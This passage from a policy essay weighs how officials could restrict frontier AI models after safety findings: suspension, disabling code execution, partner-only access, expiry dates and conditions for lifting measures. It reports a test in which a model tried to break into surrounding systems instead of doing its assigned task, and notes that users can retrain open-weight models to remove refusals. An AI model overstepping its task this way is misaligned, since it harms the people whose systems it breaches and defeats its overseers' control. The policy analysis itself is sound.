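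Suppose there is also a 5 percent chance that the narrow finding is the first sign of a universal jailbreak, which would cause the same $200 million of damage a day. The expected cost of the classifier rises to about $7.6 million a day, and switching off code execution becomes the best choice at about $6.1 million. Full suspension would be better only if the chance were above roughly 22 percent. An official who can only suspend the model or do nothing might reasonably suspend it over a very small risk, but one who can also switch off a single function needs much stronger evidence to justify full suspension.

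Nobody knows these numbers precisely, and averages are a poor guide when one success could be irreversible, as in biology. Officials should then count the worst outcomes more heavily. On a Friday night they would probably use something simpler:

| Finding | Fix expected within days | No fix in sight |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Monitor and tighten the classifier | Keep the classifier strict, add usage limits |
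| Severe but unconfirmed | Switch off the function for up to 72 hours while testers work | The same, then decide on the test results |
| Severe and confirmed | Suspend, or limit access to partners, until the patch passes | Limit access to vetted partners, with regular reviews |

### Released weights and problems without a quick fix

Of these measures, only delay is much use for an open-weight model, because the developer can't recall or control the copies and users can retrain the model to remove its refusals. An official with doubts about such a model has to act before its release. Afterwards, the government can only help defenders repair the weaknesses that the model is good at finding. The same is true of a hosted model if someone steals its weights.

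Some problems with hosted models have no quick fix. For example, defenders and attackers make similar requests. Anthropic gave this as a reason for limiting Mythos-class models, and wrote that as far as it knew, no developer had yet built safeguards that were both strong and precise enough. A "temporary" partner list can therefore last for months. By then it is effectively a licensing system, and it needs published criteria and an appeals process, which people might do without for a week.

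Vetting customers also doesn't help when the danger comes from the model itself. OpenAI tested whether its models would try to break into surrounding systems instead of solving their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56 percent of tests where it was instructed to develop exploits and its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never did. A trustworthy hospital running a model like Sol could still cause a break-in. Officials would need monitoring that can stop a task partway, which OpenAI says it has added for Astra, or would have to suspend the function.

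### Expiry dates and conditions for lifting a measure

Every measure should have an end date, and the measures that disrupt users most should expire soonest. A suspension might last 72 hours, a restriction to listed partners two weeks, and a stricter classifier a month. An official who wants to renew a measure should have to cite test results from the current version of the model. A second renewal should need the agreement of someone who took no part in the original order.

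The order could state that when a suspension expires, trusted partners get access to the model, and that when the partner-only restriction expires, the public gets access with the strict classifier in place. If the government missed a deadline, the developer could then offer the model to more users, but the public would keep some protection because a dangerous model would not return to everyone at once.

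The order should also state what the developer must do for the measure to be lifted. If the condition were unbeatable guardrails, as officials reportedly demanded in June, the measure would never end. A usable condition would be that the new classifier lets through no more than 3 of 300 secret variants of the jailbreak, and that CAISI's testers find no wider version of it in two days. In the EU, the Commission could make the developer's promises binding. In the US, Commerce could write the conditions into its letter.

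These measures should also limit the disruption to harmless users. If the new classifier blocks more ordinary coding requests than the old one, the developer should have a deadline for reducing that number. Otherwise the developer may leave the strict setting in place, because officials will complain much more about a missed attack than about blocked coding requests.

When a fix is ready before the measure expires, the developer should be able to request a new test immediately and get an answer within a day, so that a patch finished on Saturday doesn't wait for a review scheduled for the following Friday.
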